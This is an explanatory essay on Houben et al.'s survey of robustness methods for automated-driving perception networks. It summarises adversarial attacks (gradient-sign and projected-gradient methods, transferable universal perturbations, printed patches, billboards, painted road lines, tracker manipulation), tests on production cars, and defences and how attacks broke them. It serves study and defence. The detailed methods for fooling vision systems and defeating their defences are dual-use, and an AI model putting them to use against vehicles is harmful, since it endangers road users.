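# Robust training and adversarial attacks in Houben et al.'s survey of practical methods for AI safety

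## What is the survey, and what does it mean by robustness?

A self-driving car has to work out from its sensors where the road runs and who is standing on it. Developers increasingly give that job to a perception network, a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a description of the car's surroundings. Some perception networks do object detection: they find objects in an image and draw a box around each. Others do semantic segmentation: they assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. Both kinds learn from example images rather than from rules an engineer could check line by line, and both can fail when a new image differs from those examples, sometimes in ways no person would notice.

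*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) reviews proposed methods for finding, measuring and reducing such failures. Its subtitle describes them as practical methods for "AI safety", used here in the engineering sense of keeping a machine from hurting people. Most of the examples come from automated driving.

### Where the survey came from

The survey grew out of KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"), a German research project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022) puts the budget at €41 million, including €19.2 million from the federal economics ministry. Volkswagen led the 24 partners. Fraunhofer IAIS, a public institute for applied research near Bonn, was deputy leader and scientific coordinator. Audi, BMW and Opel took part, as did the suppliers Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF, several technology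 firms, and a group of universities and research institutes. Many of the people judging these methods therefore worked for companies that would have to use them in cars.

Sebastian Houben, the first of the survey's 41 authors, took over as the project's lead within Fraunhofer IAIS in early 2020. Since October 2021 he has been a professor at Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg (H-BRS), a university of applied sciences, and H-BRS's *Prof. Dr. Sebastian Houben joins Autonomous Systems Group* (2021) lists robustness among his research interests. The survey's preprint came out in April 2021. Tim Fingscheidt of TU Braunschweig had seen an early draft and thought it too good to remain a project deliverable. *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022), an open-access book, opens with the survey, followed by fourteen chapters of new research. Houben, Abrecht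 and colleagues (2022) published the chapter version in June 2022 under the same title as the preprint.

Nearly every part of the preprint lists its own authors. Houben is listed on the introduction, along with Michael Mock, Timo Sämann, Gesina Schwalbe and Joachim Sicking, but not on any of the parts about robustness.

| Part of the preprint | Who signed it |
|---|---|
| Robust training: opening, and changes to the loss function | Nikhil Kapoor (Volkswagen) |
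| Robust training: hyperparameter optimisation | Seyed Eghbal Ghobadi and Patrick Feifel (Opel) |
| Robust training: domain generalization | Firas Mualla (ZF) |
| Adversarial attacks: opening | Andreas Bär (TU Braunschweig) |
| Adversarial attacks: attacks and defences | Bär, Ghobadi and Ahmed Hammam (Opel) |
| Adversarial attacks: more realistic attacks | Svetlana Pavlitskaya (FZI Karlsruhe) |

The 2022 chapter drops these signatures, so all 41 authors are formally responsible for all of it. The judgements on robustness did not change. The main additions are pointers to research chapters later in the book, such as one on training a segmentation network to estimate depth as well, which made the network more robust. The abstract is also blunter and now defines a "safety concern" as a property that rules out deployment, because no argument or experiment can help to assess the remaining risk.

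Two of the survey's nine chapters on methods cover robust training and adversarial attacks. The others deal with topics including the choice of training data, interpretability, uncertainty, and the compression of networks for small on-board computers.

### Two kinds of robustness

Kapoor opens the chapter on robust training by distinguishing two kinds of robustness. Adversarial robustness is how well a network keeps its correct output under deliberately chosen alterations, and corruption robustness is how well it does so under ordinary disturbances such as noise, blur, fog or snow. Kapoor writes that adversarial robustness "might be more of a security issue than a safety issue", whereas corruption robustness is highly relevant to safety.

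The ranking relies on a distinction engineers routinely make between safety, which concerns unintended harm, and security, which concerns harm caused by an attacker. Fog is a safety problem, and a manufacturer can look up how often it occurs in a given region and season and use that figure in a risk assessment. Attacks have no such base rate, because attackers choose when to act and adapt to the defences they find.

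That seems a fair reason to give the two problems to different teams, but a weaker reason to worry less about attacks. A pedestrian is in the same danger whether the network misses them because of a doctored image or because of fog. Bär, opening the next chapter of the same survey, writes that the more realistic attacks do threaten safety-critical applications, such as perception in autonomous vehicles. Kapoor's "might" is compatible with this, and neither the preprint nor the 2022 chapter resolves the question. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argue in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that if an imperceptible change can flip a network's answer, the network has not learned the underlying concept robustly. On that view, attacks are also a diagnostic test of what the network has learned, even where no real attacker is expected.

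Kapoor considers corruption robustness more important for safety than adversarial robustness, but research has focused more on the latter. In the section on loss functions (measures of how wrong an output is, which training tries to reduce), Kapoor finds many more methods for adversarial robustness than for corruption robustness.

Kapoor counts as robust training any change to a network's architecture or training that aims to improve one of the two kinds of robustness. The first section under that heading, Ghobadi and Feifel's review of hyperparameter optimisation, does not fit this definition. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers fix before training starts, such as the learning rate or the number of images per training step. Engineers search for the settings that minimise an objective computed from the network's loss on a validation set, images held back from training. The objective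 does not specifically involve disturbed images, whether an attacker or the weather disturbed them. The search would serve robustness if an engineer filled the validation set with foggy or attacked images, but Ghobadi and Feifel do not propose this. Their section uses the word "robustness" only for something that one family of search algorithms lacks when engineers apply it to deep networks. The 2022 chapter keeps the section in the same place.

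### How an attacker makes an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a network gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. They succeeded on every image they tried. In one set of pictures, alterations that a viewer can hardly see made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label every image an ostrich.

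Most later attacks reverse the problem. The attacker first sets a limit on the size of the perturbation δ, the list of amounts added to the pixel values, and then looks for the δ within that limit that makes the loss L as large as possible. The size is measured by a norm, usually the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Under this norm, the limit means that no value changes by more than a small number ε.

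Searching all such perturbations is hopeless, but the gradient offers a short cut. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L, gives for each pixel value the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of each entry and moving every value by the full budget in that direction:

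x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because the same procedure that computes gradients during training delivers ∇L in a single pass. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, it made one well-trained network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. (A budget of 0.25 sounds enormous, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people still read them easily.)

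A single step trusts the gradient at the starting image, and the gradient can change along the way. Projected gradient descent repeats the move in smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The symbol Π stands for the projection. If a step moves a value more than ε from its original, the projection brings it back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that the method might miss isolated perturbations that are far worse. Withstanding projected gradient descent is therefore a hard test, but passing it doesn't prove that a network is safe against every perturbation within ε.

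Both formulas also apply to detectors and segmentation networks, which, like classifiers, have a loss with a gradient. Even so, Bär, Ghobadi and Hammam found that most published attacks targeted image classifiers and only a few targeted the tasks that a car needs.

Both methods assume that the attacker can compute ∇L, which normally means having the network itself. Bär calls this a white-box attack: one made with full knowledge of the network, including its parameters and architecture and perhaps even its training data. A black-box attack is one made without knowledge of the network's internals. (Bär cites DeepFool as a black-box method, and the 2022 chapter repeats the citation. It looks like a slip, since DeepFool follows the network's gradients.)

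Black-box attacks work because adversarial examples transfer between networks. The attacker trains a substitute network, creates adversarial examples that fool it, and uses them on the real target. When Szegedy and colleagues tested small digit classifiers, images altered to fool one network also fooled a second, somewhat smaller one 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise never did. Bär, Ghobadi and Hammam point out that a real attacker usually lacks white-box access, and single out universal perturbations as the real threat. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that spoils the output on many different images, and such patterns transfer particularly well. Pavlitskaya's section covers attacks that must still work when captured by a camera and in changing light. These are usually adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that an attacker could print.

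### Why random noise does far less

Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple classifier to explain why a change of one or two brightness levels can matter at all. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and decides by the sign of the total. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one. Every change then increases the total, and across a great many pixels these small increases add up to a large one.

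Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel, which makes 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.001, and let the attacker move each value by 2/255, two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The score shifts by

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

The attack moves the image's score from 0.5, on the correct side, to −0.68, on the wrong side. The attacker did not need the whole budget, because changing each value by 0.85/255, less than one brightness step, already brings the score to zero. Larger images are more vulnerable because, for the same change to each value, the shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of values.

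If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each move, roughly half of the moves raise the score and the other half lower it, so they almost cancel. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.001, the typical shift (the standard deviation) is about 0.003, smaller than the attacker's by a factor of 388, the square root of 150,528. Random noise would have to move each value by about three times the entire range from black to white to typically shift the score by 1.18.

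The square root is a general result for linear classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves it for changes measured by Euclidean length. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended it to other measures of size, including the maximum norm. Under that norm, the factor depends on how the classifier's weights are spread across the pixel values. It is about 310 in the example when the weights point in a random direction, but the attacker has no advantage if the classifier uses only one pixel value. Franceschi and colleagues also showed that the result holds for non-linear networks wherever the boundary between two classes is almost flat near the image, and their experiments on deep image classifiers matched the prediction well.

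It is less certain that linearity is the real cause in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found considerable non-linear behaviour even within a small perturbation, with more of it in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions. The arithmetic above shows that many tiny changes are enough to cause an error, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a perception network.

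Experiments show a clear gap between the two kinds of robustness. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes of roughly a sixteenth of that strength reduced accuracy to zero. Training on random noise does not close the gap. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network without that training. These results are good support for Kapoor's decision to keep the two kinds of robustness apart, since a network can be very robust to random noise and have almost no robustness to adversarial changes.

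Ordinary disturbances may still be harmful. Fog washes out whole regions of an image together, rather than changing each pixel independently at random. It changes brightness by far more than two steps, and no budget ε limits the change.

### What a safety argument needs

KI Absicherung aimed to produce a safety argument rather than a single robust network. A safety argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. An engineer states what the perception network must achieve and attaches test results to each claim. The argument also records where the network cannot always meet a requirement. Fraunhofer IKS, another of the partners, describes working these remaining risks, both ethical and technical, into the argument's structure. Agreement on how to do all this is still being worked out. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a follow-up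 project with a budget of €34.5 million, which runs until February 2028 and is meant to supply a uniform, traceable proof of safety for AI in automated vehicles.

A robustness score is one piece of evidence in such a case. A result against projected gradient descent at 2/255 supports a claim about small digital alterations, but not one about snow. Kapoor warns that developers risk becoming overconfident in their network if they don't thoroughly test it against the disturbances a car will really meet, and that this overconfidence itself harms safety.

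According to the survey's closing discussion, which has no named authors, the methods it reviews "will not provide safe ML systems as such", and neither will later versions of them, because nobody can fully quantify the real-world settings in which the systems must work. Developers will also need practical experience with the methods, and will have to test in varied situations whether the safety argument they build from that experience holds. Houben and four co-authors write in the introduction that most safety mechanisms deal with one particular weakness, so the safety argument for a complex system will often have to rest on several mechanisms together.

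## Do attacks on perception networks work in the physical world?

Projected gradient descent needs the network's gradients and changes pixel values directly. An attacker at the roadside has no access to the car's network or camera feed, and can only change what the camera sees. Researchers have found ways around each obstacle, but usually not both at once. Most of the attacks failed in the largest test on production cars, where both obstacles were present.

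### Attacking a network without having it

An ordinary attack computes a new perturbation for every image, which is hardly practical against a moving car that takes thirty pictures a second. With a universal perturbation, the attacker optimises once, over thousands of images, and then adds the result unchanged to new ones. The optimisation still needs a substitute network (or surrogate model), but the attacker can download a public network that does the same job as the target instead of training one.

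Bär, Ghobadi and Hammam's warning about universal perturbations in the survey rests on a study that Bär co-wrote. Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, compared four image classifiers and found that their first layers respond to images in fairly similar ways, while their deeper layers mostly do not. They therefore designed a pattern that disturbs the first layer in particular, as well as raising the loss. It could change no pixel value by more than 10 of the 255 brightness steps. They added it to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and counted how often the network's label changed:

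| Pattern made on | Tested on VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.70% | 86.67% | 49.98% | 36.34% |
| VGG-19 | 84.77% | 94.00% | 47.24% | 36.46% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.49% | 72.18% | 90.46% | 50.46% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.19% | 82.36% | 76.04% | 90.40% |

The pattern made on ResNet-152, the deepest of the four, changed an average of 81.53% of the labels on the other three networks. The one made on VGG-16 averaged 57.66%. Against ResNet-152 it managed only 36.34%, where an older universal attack had reached 63.40%. So the transfer is real, but an attacker who doesn't know the target can't tell in advance which cell of the table applies. All four networks had also learned from ImageNet. A carmaker trains on its own recordings, usually for detection or segmentation, and these figures say little about how well a pattern would carry over to such a network. (In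 the 2022 chapter, Houben et al. point to a later chapter of the same book that extends the method to segmentation.)

A bigger difficulty is that the pattern covers the whole image. An attacker could achieve this physically by tampering with the camera, for example with the dotted sticker proposed in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). Otherwise the attacker has to put the pattern on an object, where it fills only part of the image and looks different from every distance and angle.

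### Making a pattern survive the camera

In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may change the pixels in one small region as much as they like, even if the change is visible. A change too small to see, such as two brightness steps, would probably not survive a printer and a camera anyway. The patch still has to work when the car is ten metres closer, when the sun is behind a cloud and when the printer has got the colours slightly wrong.

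The usual solution is called expectation over transformation. The attacker optimises the average result over many simulated viewing conditions instead of the result on one image. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, write the goal as finding the patch δ that maximises

E[L(f(A(δ, x, t)), y)]

Here x is a training image and y is its correct answer. A random transformation t turns, moves, resizes or brightens the patch, A places the result in the image, f is the network and L is its loss. E is the average over images and transformations. A patch that works only from straight ahead in bright light scores badly on this average, so the optimisation discards it. The average includes only the conditions the attacker thought of, and simulated changes can miss physical effects. For this reason, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*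 (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) added photographs of real signs in varied conditions.

### Road signs, people and whole scenes

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, up to 40 feet away. A classifier they had trained on American road signs classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photo. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Against a second classifier, similar stickers succeeded from 80% of the fixed positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

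These were white-box attacks on classifiers the team had built, and it cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With partly random crops, the classifiers output the attacker's chosen label only 70% and 60% of the time, though they still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of cases. The experiment is good evidence that an adversarial pattern can still work when it is printed on paper and filmed in daylight by a moving camera. But it did not test the detector that a car needs to find a sign before classifying it.

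Pavlitskaya, who wrote the survey's section on realistic attacks, considers detectors harder to attack than classifiers. A classifier gives the whole image one label, so a patch that resembles a toaster strongly enough changes the label to "toaster" whatever else is in view. A detector makes separate predictions for many regions of the image, so the same patch would only add a toaster to the detected objects, and a pedestrian next to it would still be detected. To hide the pedestrian, the patch has to suppress every candidate box that covers them. When Lee and Kolter repeated an earlier patch attack, the detector often recognised the patch with high confidence and still detected everything else. *Adversarial camera stickers* cites an experiment in which the stop-sign stickers failed against standard detectors, though Eykholt and colleagues later adapted their method to one such detector.

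People are harder to hide than stop signs, because they differ in clothing, size and posture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of the body. When they pasted it digitally into photographs of pedestrians, the detector YOLOv2 raised only 26.46% of its original alarms. With a patch of random noise it raised 87.14%, so the pattern mattered far more than covering part of the body. The team also filmed people holding a printed copy and thought it worked quite well, but gave no success rate. The effect depended on where the person held the patch and transferred poorly to a detector with a different architecture. Pavlitskaya lists this attack among those that pose "a provable threat to autonomous vehicles", which seems too strong for a digital test aimed at surveillance cameras.

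Lee and Kolter tried to make a patch that, placed anywhere in view, would cause a detector to miss objects the patch did not touch. They measured its effect by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects and placing its boxes accurately. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the patch reduced YOLOv3's score from 55.4 to 13.8. At the confidence threshold normally used for live video, the score fell from 40.9 to 7.2. Only a version with colour values outside the range an image can contain brought the score close to zero. When Lee and Kolter held a printed copy in front of a webcam, it had less effect on distant objects, and the detector still found some objects with high confidence. Houben et al. overstate the result when they write that "all detections in an image can be successfully suppressed" with this method.

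Printing can make an attack fail completely. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a trial in which a drone filmed printed patches meant to hide a nearby Jeep. The team expected the patches to fail above a certain height, but found no frame in which they worked as intended.

### Networks that steer

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into driving commands, without a separate description of the surroundings. Researchers can therefore measure an attack on it by how many degrees it changes the steering angle, or by how many crashes it causes.

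In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) optimised a single billboard image over all the frames a passing car would record. They attacked four steering networks, three of them based on Nvidia's DAVE design. When they inserted the billboard digitally into existing driving footage, the average steering error reached 41.93° in the worst case. One network was much less sensitive, with average errors as low as 0.44° in some scenes. Its developers had trained it on images cropped to the road surface, which made it less likely to react to a billboard.

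The team then put up a real billboard on a campus and drove past it at 20 mph in sunshine, under cloud and at dusk. The average steering errors ranged from 4.86° to 26.44°. The paper's rough formula treats the steering error as an error in the car's direction of travel, and it gives a sideways drift of 0.15 to 0.80 metres in 0.2 seconds at that speed. This drift was calculated, not observed, because a person drove the car and the networks processed the recorded video afterwards. A real steering error would have changed the car's position and hence its next view of the billboard, possibly for the better.

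In a simulator, a model's steering affects what it sees next. Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on the roads of the driving simulator CARLA and let two end-to-end models drive over them. Without using gradients, they tried lines at many positions and angles, including 375 arrangements of double lines for a right turn, and recorded what the car did. Some of the patterns sent both models out of their lane or off the road. On one right turn, the steering command changed from +0.58 (right) to −0.18 (left). The same model gave −0.24 on an ordinary left turn, and a visualisation of its activity suggests that it mistook the lines for a kerb. The attacks were much less effective on a straight road. A follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019),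 searched for the lines more systematically and again caused lane violations and crashes in a range of simulated situations.

### What happens after detection

Pavlitskaya ends by cautioning that research on realistic attacks, especially with physical tests, was "currently in the starting phase", and that nobody had established whether existing attacks affect later stages of a driving system. Houben et al. kept both reservations in the 2022 chapter.

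The exception Pavlitskaya mentions concerns tracking, which links detections from successive frames into the path of one object. Jia, Lu and colleagues point out in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) that trackers exist partly to compensate for a detector's mistakes. With commonly recommended settings and 30 frames per second, a tracker keeps a lost object for 60 frames, or two seconds, before deleting it, and accepts a new object only after 6 frames.

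This makes hiding an object much harder. Suppose a patch hides an object from the detector with probability p in each frame, independently of the other frames. The chance of hiding it 60 times in a row is p⁶⁰, which is about 0.2% for a patch that works 90% of the time and only 36% for one that works 98.3% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, for instance at particular distances, so these figures are only a rough guide. But a high success rate per frame doesn't mean the car will lose track of the object.

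Jia and colleagues then found a way to exploit the tracker's smoothing. The tracker estimates each object's velocity from its recent positions. For a frame or two, their attack erases the real box and adds a false one slightly to the side. The tracker calculates that the object is moving that way, and when the attack stops, the tracker no longer matches the real object to its old path. A parked car can then seem to pull out into the road for up to two seconds, or a car in front can vanish from the tracker's output for a fifth of a second. The attack succeeded nearly every time when the team manipulated three consecutive frames, while hiding the object worked at most 25% of the time.

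Pavlitskaya's criticism of the evidence is fair because the team used 20 hand-picked video clips and altered them digitally. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) later extended the idea to pedestrian trackers and reported better results than attacks on detection alone. Whether an error carries through to a later stage seems to depend on whether the attacker designed it to affect that stage.

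### Tests on production cars

At least one physical test on a commercial system predates the survey, although Pavlitskaya's section does not mention it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports a black-box attack that consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving. The result left open whether the same kind of sign would fool other cars.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and generated each one using two public detectors as surrogates. Some of the cars recognise only stop signs or only speed limits, so there were 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They tested each combination in three drives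 at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which involved the same car, the attack hid the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Eykholt and colleagues had defended white-box tests partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse engineer a car's network. Wang and colleagues know of no method that does this for commercial sign recognition in general.

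Wang and colleagues suspect that one major reason for the failures is that cars remember signs they have detected. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to succeed only once. If the car has n independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works with probability p each time, hiding succeeds with probability pⁿ and faking with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.5 and n = 10, hiding succeeds 0.1% of the time and faking 99.9%. When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for memory, some with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

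Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the car that failed twice remembered signs. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own networks probably matter at least as much. The tests on the cars also covered only attacks that hide signs. Attacks that use fake signs, which memory should make easier, could well have succeeded much more often.

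Pavlitskaya's description of a "starting phase" is therefore out of date for traffic signs, and the more realistic tests have mostly made the threat look smaller. Much less is settled about how attacks affect the car as a whole. Wang and colleagues judged success by the sign shown to the driver, not by whether a car braked or sped up. None of the experiments described here checked whether a second kind of sensor would have corrected the camera's error. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, might detect a pedestrian whom a patch has hidden from the camera, but it would be little help in reading a printed speed limit. Other sensors can also be attacked. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks on lidar and radar, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) deals with attacks on thermal cameras.

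### Security or safety?

These results give some support to Kapoor's suggestion that adversarial robustness may be more of a security issue than a safety issue. A safety engineer would be wrong to use 6.67% in a risk assessment, because attackers would look for the combination that works, and that combination succeeded in all three attempts against one car's stop sign recognition. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer, as security researchers do with software flaws.

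The division is less clear for the painted lines. Boloor and colleagues chose them partly because they resemble tyre marks and other common road blemishes. If a network mistakes such marks for a kerb, a car could crash without any attacker. An attack found by a security team would then have exposed an ordinary safety fault, and an engineer could count how often similar marks occur.

A car that remembers signs copes better with everyday driving, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry briefly blocks the view. But this memory also makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a fake one, so the engineers who decide how long a car remembers a sign also need to know how easily an attacker could fake one.

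## Which defences against adversarial attacks hold up?

Storing road signs in a car's memory makes it harder to attack the car by hiding a sign, but its perception network is as easy to fool as before. To protect the network itself, developers can either change it or leave it alone and filter its inputs and outputs. In the survey by Houben and colleagues, Bär, Ghobadi and Hammam call these model-specific and model-agnostic defences. A model-specific defence alters the network's architecture, training procedure, training data or weights. A model-agnostic defence treats the network as a black box, so developers can use the same defence on another network.

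Defences differ in the evidence that supports them, which matters for a safety argument. An empirical defence has withstood the attacks tried on it, while a certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated size alters the output. Nearly all the defences in the survey are empirical, and better attacks have defeated several of them, in some cases before the survey's preprint appeared.

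### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard model-specific defence. The network trains on adversarial examples made against it during training, and the goal is

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and E is the average over training images x with correct answers y. For each image, the inner maximum is the worst loss that any perturbation δ within the budget ε can cause. The outer minimum is the choice of weights that makes this worst loss as small as possible on average.

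The training program approximates the inner maximum with a few steps of projected gradient descent. It then holds the resulting δ fixed, computes the gradient of the loss on x + δ with respect to the weights, and uses it to adjust the weights. It has to compute new attacks for the next batch of images because the network has changed.

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With seven steps, plus the usual two passes to adjust the weights, training takes about eight times as much computation as normal.

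Bär, Ghobadi and Hammam consider adversarial training one of the most effective defences, but say it makes training slow. Their claim about its effectiveness has held up well. Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 8/255. Their network classified 45.8% of attacked images correctly, compared with 3.5% for the same architecture after normal training. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

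The complaint about training time was already partly out of date. In January 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* that training with a single attack step is enough if the step starts from a random point within the budget. They reached 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training. But this method can lead to what they called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly learns to resist only the one-step attack and its accuracy against longer attacks collapses. The developer therefore has to keep checking the network with a stronger attack than the one used for training.

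In 2024 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura reported 74% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using far more computation and many synthetic images. Their projections level off near 90%. People's accuracy in a small test also levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images no longer showed their original subject.

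All these results are for classifying images of 32 by 32 pixels. For segmentation, Croce, Singh and Hein built stronger attacks in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* and found that earlier adversarially trained networks had little or no robustness. These networks had looked much more robust because an attack on segmentation must change thousands of pixel labels at once, a harder optimisation problem that older attacks solved badly. Croce and colleagues did train robust segmentation networks by starting from a network already adversarially trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which also cut training time by a factor of up to six.

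### Changing the loss instead

Kapoor's section on loss functions lists several cheaper alternatives. Curvature regularisation, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is the easiest to connect with adversarial training. Near an image x, the loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H holds the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the gradient itself changes. If they are large, the loss can climb steeply a short distance away even where the gradient at x is small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that adversarial training makes the loss surface much less curved, and tried to produce the same effect directly. H is far too large to compute for a real image, so they compared gradients at two nearby points and added a penalty proportional to

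‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z is the direction given by the signs of the gradient and h is a small step. No multi-step attack is needed, and they reported robustness on a par with adversarial training.

AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, allows a fairer comparison. One of the four uses no gradients at all. The public leaderboard RobustBench gives these results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

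| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Curvature regularisation | 83.1% | 38.5% |
| Separating the classes' internal features, Mustafa and colleagues | 89.2% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Curvature regularisation keeps most of its benefit, but the method by Mustafa and colleagues, which Kapoor describes first, keeps almost none. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, including the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, another loss on Kapoor's list. Kapoor was right to warn that researchers had tested these methods against only a few types of attack.

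Two citations in this passage lead to the wrong papers. The citation for Mustafa et al. leads to *Complement Objective Training*, by Hao-Yun Chen and colleagues. The one for Chen et al. leads to *GradNorm*, by Zhao Chen and colleagues, which balances losses in multi-task networks and isn't a defence. The preprint cites the correct Mustafa paper in the next chapter, as an example of denoising layers. The 2022 version in the book by Fingscheidt and colleagues repeats both errors.

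### Why hiding the gradient fails

Most model-agnostic defences process the image before it reaches the network, for example by compressing it as a JPEG or applying random transformations, in the hope of destroying the attacker's pattern. Bär, Ghobadi and Hammam write that developers should favour model-agnostic defences because they transfer easily. They add that most of these defences rely on gradient masking, which hides the gradients that attacks follow without removing the network's errors, and that this is not enough for a reliable defence.

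Houben et al. support the second point with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and its claimed robustness held up.

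Masking the gradient is a weak defence because attackers can approximate it. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent gets stuck. But a useful pre-processing step g leaves the image looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker therefore applies g in the forward pass but computes the gradient in the backward pass as if g(x) = x. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. Mualla's section of the survey describes the same trick as an ordinary tool for training networks with rounded weights. If g is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as designers of adversarial patches do over viewing conditions.

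The survey prefers model-agnostic defences, but the defences it lists gave little support for that preference. Bär, Ghobadi and Hammam seem to have noticed this, since they call for new ways to design such defences.

### Detecting attacks

A system could detect an attacked image and hand over to a fallback instead of trying to correct the image. Bär, Ghobadi and Hammam call detection "a new trend". One of their examples is a method by Feinman and colleagues that runs the network repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off, and raises an alarm if the answers disagree. They write that Feinman and colleagues "proved" that attacks usually make the network uncertain in this way.

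In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods, including this one, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They got past all ten, usually by adding the detector's output to the loss that the attack optimises. Feinman's uncertainty test was the hardest to beat, but larger perturbations that were still hard to see defeated it too. The survey cites this paper only in the chapter's opening, as an example of a white-box attack, and its passage on detection doesn't mention that the idea had already failed a serious test.

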